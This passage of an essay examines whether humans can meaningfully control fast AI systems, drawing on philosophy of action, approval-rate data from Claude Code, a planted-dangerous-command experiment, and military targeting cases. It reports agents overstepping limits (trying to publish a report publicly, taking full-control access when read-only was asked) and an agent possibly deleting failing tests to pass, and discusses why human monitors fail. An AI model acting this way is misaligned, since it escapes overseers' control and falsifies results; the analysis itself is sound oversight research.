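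Whoever set the delay may also have had a good reason for it. Recklessness requires an *unjustifiable* risk, and a commander whose crew has seconds to respond to a missile cannot control the missile's speed. A company does not have that excuse if its agent could easily have waited for an answer.

Even a manager who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk did not choose the particular harm. She may expect overseers to miss one bad action in a thousand without knowing that it will be the deletion of a hospital's records. Taking such a risk can be enough for blame, just as Decina did not need to foresee which children he would hit. But it does not give her real-time control, and it may not give her much advance control either. Decina could have left his car at home, but he had no way to make it stop by itself if he passed out. The manager can often do more, such as blocking the agent from deleting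 anything without a backup. If she does not, a court may find her responsible for a deletion that neither she nor the overseer controlled.

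## Control without deliberation at the moment of action

A court can hold a manager responsible for a deletion she did not control, so legal responsibility is an unreliable guide to what control is. Philosophers have tried to define control directly, and one of their best-known examples is a driver who does nothing.

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Frankfurt thought that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013).

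Frankfurt wanted to distinguish actions from movements that merely serve a purpose. Carter recounts Frankfurt's example of the pupil, which widens as the light fades. This response is useful, but the person does not guide it. Automatic emergency braking is more like the pupil than like coasting, because the car responds to the road and the driver finds out afterwards.

The coasting driver can stop his action by a conscious decision, which is all that premise (1) requires, so his case doesn't refute it. His case does count against the stronger view that a person controls an action only if she consciously decides on it just before it happens.

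The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that the driver must at least want or intend to coast, and that this desire or intention causes the coasting. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home, letting the car roll because that suits him. This disagreement matters little for fast systems, because the driver could have formed either intention at the top of the hill.

### Changing the brakes, the view and the driver

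Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), the driver takes a second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres a second every second. The car stops in about 31 metres. If the brakes take two seconds to respond to the pedal, it stops in about 61 metres.

A child steps out 40 metres ahead. With good brakes, the car stops 9 metres short. With the slow ones, it reaches the child at full speed, a third of a second before the brakes start to work. But if the obstacle is a closed gate 200 metres away, the driver can stop in time with either set of brakes. Slow brakes therefore remove his control over some hazards but not others, so simply saying that he does or doesn't have control of the car would be misleading.

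In another version, the brakes are perfect but fog hides the road. The driver can stop the car whenever he likes and would brake for the child if he knew about her, but the fog keeps him from responding to her. He can't control whether he hits her except by stopping until the fog lifts. Similarly, an overseer who can't follow what a system is doing may still be able to switch it off for the day.

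The driver may also be the problem. If he is asleep, good brakes and a clear view are no use. If he is awake but would not brake for anyone, premise (1) does not rule out control, because he has the power to stop. On Frankfurt's account, however, the car is not under his guidance, because he is not prepared to intervene. Frankfurt's answer is better for judging oversight, since the child is no safer with this driver than with no driver. An overseer who would have approved any action is in the same position.

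### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of guidance into a theory of moral responsibility. In their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012, first published in 1998), they say, as a first approximation, that a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. The "mechanism" is whatever process led to the action, such as deliberation, habit or a reflex.

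In the finished theory, the mechanism must be *moderately* responsive to reasons. It must recognise reasons for acting differently in a regular, intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least some of them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an example of how this can fail, in which an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street needing help. He recognises that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to act on that reason.

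The mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects, and she must base these views on her evidence. For example, someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that someone else put there.

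Neither condition includes a conscious decision or a minimum time. Guidance control also doesn't require the power to change what happens. Suppose a learner in a car with dual controls steers right because she wants to, and her instructor would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She guides the turn, but she couldn't have made the car go another way. Fischer and Ravizza call the power she lacks "regulative control" and think people can be morally responsible without it.

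This makes their theory a poor fit for oversight in one respect. We employ overseers to prevent harm, and an overseer who could not have changed the outcome did not prevent any, however well she responded to reasons. She needs regulative control over at least some of what the system does. Their account of a mechanism that responds to reasons is still useful, because it explains how people control things they do too quickly to think about.

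### Batters, pianists and plans

A baseball pitched at 40 metres a second takes a little over 0.4 seconds to travel the roughly 17 metres from the pitcher's hand to the plate. The swing takes about 0.15 seconds, so the batter has less than 0.3 seconds to see where the ball is going and decide whether to swing. That leaves no time to weigh reasons for and against swinging. Yet a good batter still swings or holds back for reasons, such as the ball's height and spin. He built this ability through years of practice and knows roughly when it fails, so the mechanism is also his own.

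This kind of control has a narrow range, though. The batter's swing responds to the flight of the ball, but probably not to a bird that crosses the plate at the last moment. A pianist who plays ten notes a second is limited in the same way. She does not decide on each note, but her control extends to the singer and the room, since she slows down when the singer takes a breath and plays more quietly in a small room. If she learned the piece from a misprinted score, her control does not yet extend to the misprint, and she will play the wrong note every time until somebody points it out.

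People can also prepare a quick response by planning it, without years of practice. Psychologists call plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" implementation intentions. People in the duel with the computer planned to stop if the light turned red. Similarly, an overseer might decide one morning, after as much thought as she likes, to press "stop" if the agent tries to delete anything outside the test folder. When the agent tries to delete something that afternoon, she only has to recognise the folder's name.

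Wigley (2007), in *Automaticity, consciousness and moral responsibility*, thinks plans of this sort explain why we can blame people for what they do automatically but not for what they do while sleepwalking. Unlike a sleepwalker, someone acting automatically can programme beforehand what will start the behaviour and what will interrupt it. But a plan works only for the cue that the planner chose. If someone has put the only copy of the patient records in the test folder, the overseer will let the deletion through even though she follows her plan correctly.

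### A driver who swerves

Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, ask what makes people accountable for such quick actions. In one case, a child runs in front of Tim's new Volvo, and he drives into an embankment to avoid her. He is barely aware of her before he acts. In another, the man in front of Neil drops a fifty-dollar bill, and Neil pockets it before he has time to think. Most people would praise Tim and blame Neil, although neither deliberated.

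Perhaps their opportunity to deliberate is what matters. Levy and Bayne accept that Neil had one. Tim hardly did, and he would have been foolish to take it, because he would have lost the chance to save the child. We also can't always trace responsibility back to an earlier decision, as the law does with drivers who ignore their epilepsy. That works for habits people have carelessly let themselves form, but Tim's reaction may be partly inborn. Levy and Bayne also consider whether we are responsible for quick actions because they reveal character, but point out that we would excuse a violent man who attacked someone in his sleep, even though the attack was in character.

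They settle on control as the difference between habitual action and sleepwalking. An experienced driver on a familiar road steers automatically, but if something unexpected happens, his conscious attention returns at once. He remains ready to take over from his habits, much as Frankfurt's driver remains ready to brake. When something frustrates a sleepwalker, he becomes confused or violent, and conscious control does not return.

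This works well for the familiar road but less well for Tim, whose car would have hit the embankment before he could have taken over consciously. Guidance control explains why his swerve still seems controlled. He swerved because of the child, and would have driven on if the road had been clear.

Tim and the batter are therefore better counterexamples to premise (1) than Frankfurt's driver. Once committed, neither has time to stop by a conscious decision, yet it would be strange to say that a champion batter does not control his bat. Someone could defend the premise by insisting that he doesn't, but the premise would then be about a kind of control that people often lack over the things they do best.

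Philosophers still disagree about how much awareness responsibility requires. Levy came to think that people are responsible only if they are conscious of the facts that give their action its moral significance, according to a review of his later book (*Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, The Philosophers' Magazine). King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, hold that consciousness is relevant but not necessary. Levy's later view would excuse an overseer who clicks "approve" unaware that the request will delete patient records, at least for the click itself. But even his view does not support premise (1), because a person can be aware of a fact, such as a child in the road, without consciously deciding what to do about it.

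The same reasoning suggests a different problem with the gun that fires when a soldier's brain reacts to a target. Koecke objected that the soldier cannot veto the shot, but Tim could not veto his swerve either. A brain reaction that picks out a fighter may not distinguish one who is surrendering, and then the shot depends on too few of the relevant reasons. If this is the main fault, allowing more time or making the trigger more discriminating could fix it, though Koecke would not accept the second remedy.

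### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended guidance control from people to machines. They treat a person and an autonomous system together as one decision-making mechanism. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control, which requires more than a person's formal presence.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it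 was not tracking which animal was in the photograph.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

An aircraft's collision avoidance system can serve as a test case because it acts in split-second emergencies. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate to move the aircraft apart, and the pilots' default policy is to defer to the systems.

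The relevant human reason is to avoid a collision without endangering the people on board. The system tracks this reason if it would order a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft was on a collision course, and would not order one if the sky were clear. If the other aircraft's transponder, the radio that reports its position, is switched off, the system can't detect the aircraft, so tracking fails for that hazard. Tracking may also fail if the other pilot ignores his own system and dives when he should climb. Airline policies let a pilot override the system in such a case, but this restores tracking only if she notices the danger in time.

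Tracing leads back to the period before take-off. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check, or have someone check for her, whether the equipment will let her do what she ought to. If she skips the check and the equipment later locks her into a manoeuvre she can't correct, her responsibility traces back to the skipped check. She can't inspect everything, so she relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The designers have a duty to make her checks feasible. If the engineers know that the system misses aircraft without transponders, and accept responsibility for the consequences, tracing can succeed even for that failure.

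On this account, an ordinary avoidance manoeuvre can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions even though nobody decided on it when it happened. This challenges the inference from premises (1)–(3) to the conclusion that nobody controls a fast system. It does not refute that inference, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the two conditions as necessary and do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond, and to whose reasons.

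Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good behaviour either. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both, because the weapon does what she wants and she knows she is responsible. She can be blamed for the attack because she has control in this sense.

Tracing can fail without anyone intending harm. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that it is outside meaningful human control. They therefore reject the suggestion that following NATO's existing targeting procedures will always be enough, since a commander can follow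 them without understanding the weapon she is launching. They also reject the opposite view, that a human operator must start each attack with a decision made shortly beforehand.

### What the overseer herself needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system of people and machines, and the person who satisfies tracing may be a designer who has never met the overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the overseer. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and from this they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Each of the altered drivers lacks one of them. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, add examples of overseers who fail, including one who is being threatened and one who took the job to sabotage it.

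| Condition | What she needs | Driver who lacks it | Overseer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference | His brakes respond too late | Her stop button works only after the action is over |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help | He cannot see the road | She sees a misleading description |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it through | He is asleep | She is exhausted, or someone is threatening her |
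| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | He would not brake for anyone | She only wants to clear the queue |

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This fits the two bad drivers. The sleeping driver has no self-control at the time of the accident, so we would have to blame him for something earlier. The indifferent driver meets the first three conditions and is fully to blame, although he is no better at protecting the child than the sleeping driver.

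None of the four definitions mentions time, but time affects at least the first three. An overseer with two seconds may have a working button and a true description and still lack epistemic access, because she has read only eight words. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, so eight words could be enough if they are the right ones. Besides stopping an action, Sterz and colleagues also count reversing a faulty decision or adjusting a system's settings as influence, and an overseer may have hours to do either.

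Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call an arrangement "trivial monitoring" if the person can halt the machine but cannot otherwise affect its output. Their example is a route planner that offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore. "Trivial" is too dismissive when stopping is safe, as it is for most factory robots, but it fits better when stopping is dangerous. For example, a pilot who could only switch off the avoidance system would have to choose between its manoeuvre and a possible collision.

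### Whose reflexes are they?

All of this depends on an analogy between a person's trained reactions and a machine's. The obvious objection is that the batter's swing belongs to him and he trained it himself, while other people shaped the machine's behaviour using data the overseer has never seen, and it may fail in ways that none of them foresaw. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes failure as normal for AI agents, which have to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions. They can misread the goal, lose track of the context, misuse a tool, or appear to have succeeded when they have only partly done so. If so, calling an agent's quick decisions the overseer's own seems to blame her for someone else's product.

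One reply is that people do not design their reflexes either. Tim didn't choose to have a nervous system that makes him swerve, and a batter's coach may have shaped more of his swing than he did. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person owns a mechanism by taking responsibility for it on suitable evidence, whoever made it. Somebody could take responsibility for a machine in the same way, if the evidence were good enough. The batter has seen the results of thousands of his own swings, and pilots and regulators have long experience of collision avoidance. An overseer whose agent received a new model last week may have almost no such evidence. If the vendor can also change the agent's behaviour overnight, she is closer to the brainwashed person, who responds to reasons that someone else chose.

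Human reflexes also fail unexpectedly. Ryan said he had not meant to fire when the attendant startled him. This only partly answers the objection, because people have lived with human reflexes for a very long time and know roughly how they go wrong. A classifier that detects snow fails in a way that no human observer would. The same fault may also be present in every copy of the system, whereas one person's reflex affects only that person's actions.

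A more promising reply accepts much of the objection. If a manufacturer shaped the machine's behaviour and understands it, tracing may lead to the manufacturer, so a human may still have some control over the action even if the overseer has little. The objection is strongest for failures that nobody could have foreseen. Tracing fails for these, and they seem to be outside human control. But as with the slow brakes, the system's ordinary behaviour may still be under human control. The gap is more serious the more common such failures are, and they are probably much more common in general-purpose agents than in collision-avoidance systems.

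### The feeling of control

An overseer may feel in control of a system when she is not. If Frankfurt's driver didn't know that someone had disconnected his brakes, he would coast down the hill as contentedly as before. He would discover that he was not in control only if something got in his way.

People may also have some control over a movement without feeling that they do. Levy and Bayne describe automatic writing, in which people write without feeling that they direct the hand, although what they write seems to follow their intentions in some way. They compare it with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand reaches for cups or opens doors against his wishes, and he may have to hold it down with the other hand. Neither person feels that they are making the movement, but the automatic writer seems to have more control over it.

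A machine can make people feel that they started a movement themselves by starting it for them at the right moment. In 2019 Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes used electrical muscle stimulation to move people's fingers in response to a visual signal. When the stimulation came about 160 ms after the signal, people reacted some 80 ms faster than they did unaided, yet still tended to feel that they had started the movement. They had been about to make the same movement, so the device did what they wanted. But a device triggered only by the signal would also have moved the finger of someone who had just decided against it. An overseer wearing such a device could sincerely report that she had pressed "stop" when the device had moved her finger.

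In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the related feeling of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone, which ran into trouble ten times. Ten seconds after each alarm, the screen showed six possible actions, and people had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some people, an AI system had greyed out two, four or five of the actions.

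People with only one action available felt less responsible, less knowledgeable, and less like a cause of what happened than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Those with one action also decided faster and made better choices, since the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds. The participants were volunteers recruited online and no real drone could crash, so professional overseers might feel differently.

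In the last round, Faas and colleagues set up the task so that every action led to the drone crashing, then asked people how responsible they felt. Those who had been able to choose still felt more responsible than those who had not. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no relevant difference "pseudo-options" and give a malfunctioning stop button as one example. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to supply such choices so that overseers appear to have a say.

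Feelings of responsibility still matter for control, because a person who does not feel responsible for a system may stop checking it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include this in tracing, arguing that if commanders do not regard a weapon's actions as their own, a legal duty to take responsibility may not keep the weapon under control. But a designer could produce the same feeling without adding any control, by giving an overseer two useless buttons instead of one.

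## Approving actions one by one: decision or nominal sign-off

An overseer in the loop can stop any action by withholding approval, but she may approve whatever appears.

An approval is a *nominal sign-off* if the overseer would have given it whatever the action was. Suppose she lets a software agent delete a folder of old test files. If she would also have approved the same prompt had it named a hospital's patient records, she neither decided on nor controlled the deletion of the test files, even though she gave the right answer.

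The test can give different results for different dangers. An overseer who questions every payment but lets every deletion through makes real decisions about payments but only nominally signs off on deletions.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. That may well be true, but if 97% of the requests are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully should also approve 97%.

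The share of requests that an overseer rejects is

$$R = b\,c + (1-b)\,f$$

where $b$ is the share of requests that are bad, $c$ is the share of bad requests she rejects, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests she rejects. Suppose 3% of requests are bad. An overseer who rejects all of these and nothing else has an $R$ of 3%, and so does one who rejects 3% of everything at random. A log of approvals gives only $R$, so it can't tell the two apart.

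Researchers can avoid this problem by planting requests they know are bad. People reject a share $c$ of these. If $c$ is no higher than $f$, the content of a request doesn't affect the answer.

### One planted command

Anthropic ran such a test before it replaced most permission prompts by default with a classifier, a program that automatically blocks risky commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

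Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole picture:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check would have been most useful, compared with 15% of those it caught. The 5% figure rests on only six commands, too few to say how large the difference is.

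The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit or boredom would explain the decline. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

For the same reason, we can't tell what explains the 13.6%. Perhaps one tester in seven read everything and the rest read nothing, or perhaps everyone read about one prompt in seven. If the testers differed, an employer could choose overseers more carefully, but if everyone's attention comes and goes, it would make more sense to send them fewer prompts.

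The testers worked in a test environment where they had no code of their own to lose. This may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. That figure matters because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. But a fault in the classifier's score would not explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

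Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because cautious users may have preferred one mode to the other, and an AI model graded the harm.

Most of the testers' approvals were probably nominal, at least for this kind of danger. Some were not, since the testers rejected 13.6% of the planted prompts, while ordinary users reject only 3% of permission prompts. If the testers otherwise behave like ordinary users, the content of the command changed their answer to about one in ten planted prompts.

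### Steps and plans

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, so they can say no to the agent.

A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because she has spotted a danger, so the 39% is not a catch rate either. Still, there are good reasons to expect users to review plans better than commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user knows best whether she wants that, but a command is a line of code whose effects she may have to work out. Plans are also rarer, so she can spend longer on each. If one plan leads to 60 commands, a user with five minutes can spend them all on the plan or spend five seconds on each command.

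But a plan leaves out what the agent does when the plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier stopped both actions. A user who read "upload the report" or "set up billing access" in a plan would have had no reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and these cases show why that is risky.

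It is therefore probably best for the overseer to review the plan and the few commands that depart from it or cannot be undone. A person or program has to pick out those commands, and the overseer never sees any that are missed.

### The arithmetic of volume

If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can check 12 actions an hour, so 1,000 actions an hour need 84 reviewers. At 20 seconds a check, one reviewer can check 180 an hour, and six are enough. A manager who shortens the check this way saves 78 salaries, although the log still has a person's name beside every action.

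At the average reading speed, a person can read 79 words in 20 seconds, with no time left to open a file or ask a colleague. That may be plenty of time to approve deleting a temporary file, but it is far too little to find out whether a folder of patient records has a backup.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, compare overloaded military decision-makers to Lucy and Ethel in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. The two wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, fall behind, and hide unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve the machine's recommendations in bundles, defer to it too readily, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Their superiors might see only that the queue is moving.

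### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known report of such short checks comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which an unnamed source recalls spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that for many months this was the only check on the system's choice of person.

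The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what Human Rights Watch (2024) found. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when and where the army has used such tools.

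Good documentation shows that a tool that rates people exists, but the reports of 20-second checks come only from unnamed officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The directive doesn't contradict the officers' accounts, because soldiers can ignore a rule under pressure.

If the officers' account is accurate, their approvals depended on the target's sex. They would have stopped a strike if the supposed militant had turned out to be a woman, but they would have approved a strike on any man, so the sign-off was nominal on the most important question, whether the target was a fighter or a civilian. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, there was evidence that Lavender was wrong up to 10% of the time, and checking a target's sex would catch few of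 those errors.

People set this pace, not the machine. An officer quoted by Hill and Gerras says he spent 20 seconds on each target, did "dozens" a day, and had "zero added value as a human". At that rate, sixty targets take 20 minutes, but over an eight-hour shift he could have spent eight minutes on each. He may have had other duties, and another officer described 36,000 more targets waiting. But the army could have let those targets wait, whereas an interceptor crew can't delay an incoming missile. Even if a strike had to happen while the targeted man was at home, analysts could have checked his identity beforehand. Premise (3), that fast systems leave too little time for a conscious decision, therefore does not fit this case.

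### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in the southern town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had hit the school, and that the US government had not directly accepted blame or published its findings. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites three unnamed sources who say the military's own early assessments pointed to US responsibility.

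US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery, quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, put the pace at roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, with a human still in the loop. Reviewing each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work a day, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each for an hour would take 125 people, which is a lot of trained analysts but not an impossible number for the US military.

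More time with the same file might not have saved the school, though. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the US had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

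If these reports are right, the main error was an out-of-date record. Even a program or person reasoning perfectly from it would have chosen the wrong building. An AI error would be a bad inference from accurate data. For example, Lavender might rate a man as a likely militant because he often changes his phone, which people in a war zone do for many reasons.

AI's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).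 Accounts differ on Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

David Petraeus, the retired general in the EconoTimes headline, believes that a human made the final decision. Suppose he is right, and that this person read the whole file and rejected other targets the same morning. The approval would still have been the same whether the building was a naval base or a school, because nothing in the file distinguished them. A conscientious reviewer can therefore fail the test for nominal sign-off just as a careless one does. She would have rejected the target if she had known it was a school, as the driver in the fog would have braked if he had known about the child.

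Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automatic check for old images could well have caught this mistake, but it also gives reviewers another machine's output to trust.

### Automation bias

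People tend to trust the output of automated systems too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Keating notes that it also leads people to overlook problems the system has not flagged.

In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the command even though the evidence against it was in its text, on the screen in front of them. This may reflect trust in the agent, but the experiment does not isolate automation bias. No comparison group saw the same commands from a human colleague, so we don't know how many testers trusted the agent and how many had just stopped reading.

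Some of this trust is reasonable. If one request in 1,000 is bad and each takes 25 seconds to read, an overseer spends about seven hours reading for every bad request she finds. That is a poor use of her day if a bad request could at worst lose an hour's work, but not if it could lose patient records. But she gets used to an agent on small tasks and then brings the same habits to large ones. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) and conclude that operators review an agent's outputs less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

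Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. A targeting officer could instead look at the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the software's rating. This would take longer than 20 seconds, but the army could then learn from any disagreement between the judgement and the rating.

People sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. Keating describes a CNN report from September 2026 about an analyst who used AI and wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were already in the air, when someone discovered the error. How they discovered it is not public, so it is hard to say whether the review process worked or the military got lucky.

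### Would more time help?

Most complaints about hasty approval imply that people should have more time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, and is a quarter of the time the officers in Gaza reportedly took.

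Uri Maoz, the neuroscientist who led the charity experiment, makes a more radical objection. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), the Italian version of his April essay for MIT Technology Review, he calls it an illusion that people can intervene in a war fought with AI. Nobody fully understands how these systems work inside, so an overseer sees what a system proposes but doesn't know what it intends. If control requires knowing what the system intends, she lacks control no matter how much time she has. Maoz reaches the pessimistic conclusion without premises (2) and (3), which are about time.

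Suppose a manager tells an agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent asks to delete three tests as obsolete. They may be obsolete, or they may be the tests the program fails. The request looks the same either way, so studying it for an hour won't tell the manager which is true. Asking the agent may not help either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures.

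However, the manager could use the hour to run the three tests and learn what the deletion would hide, whatever the agent intended. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, recommends this general approach in its title. The agent's intention often hardly matters. For example, an overseer should refuse to approve deleting the only copy of the patient records even if the agent means well.

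*Measure what the machine does not what it means* also describes Minab as close to the scenario that Maoz warned about, but it seems a poor fit. If the reports about the database are right, the strike was meant to destroy a naval facility, and the reviewers shared that aim. They lacked a fact about the building that a recent photograph would have shown.

Maoz's argument is much stronger when harm comes from a series of steps that look harmless one at a time. An agent might copy a file to a shared folder in the morning and make the folder public in the afternoon. To object in the morning, the overseer has to know what the agent plans to do later. The argument is also much stronger when software chooses the options. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such military systems structure a decision before the human is involved, so an officer may carefully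 pick the best of three targets without learning why the software left out a fourth.

More time therefore helps only if the overseer can use it to learn something that isn't in the request. Maoz is right that time alone doesn't give her control, but he goes too far if he means that time can't contribute to it.

### Where approval still makes sense

Approval is most likely to be a real decision when actions are few, slow and reversible. Suppose an agent proposes one change a day to a hospital's booking page. With no queue to clear, the overseer has time to try the change on a copy of the page and ask the receptionists about it. If she approves it and it causes trouble, she can restore yesterday's version.

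Having few requests to review is not enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Overseers also need to learn what their decisions lead to. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The workload was tolerable, but over three months the tutors disliked the repetition and remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference.

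Approval is better suited to reversible actions, even though irreversible ones are where we most want someone to say no. An overseer who approves a bad reversible change will usually hear about it, and can repair the damage and learn from it, whereas her approval of an irreversible action has to be right the first time. Approval may still be worth asking for when an action is irreversible, and Anthropic, though confident in the classifier, advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But 86% of people in one experiment approved a dangerous command, so it would be reckless to make that review the only protection.

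The hospital could also plant a bad change every few weeks to see whether the overseer catches it. This might also keep her alert, because people in stop-signal experiments generally stop faster when the signals are more frequent. If she starts to miss them, the hospital will learn before a real mistake gets through that her approvals have become nominal.

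## Watching and stopping: the overseer with a stop button

When an overseer is on the loop, not intervening counts as consent, whether she has judged the action harmless, misunderstood it or left her desk.

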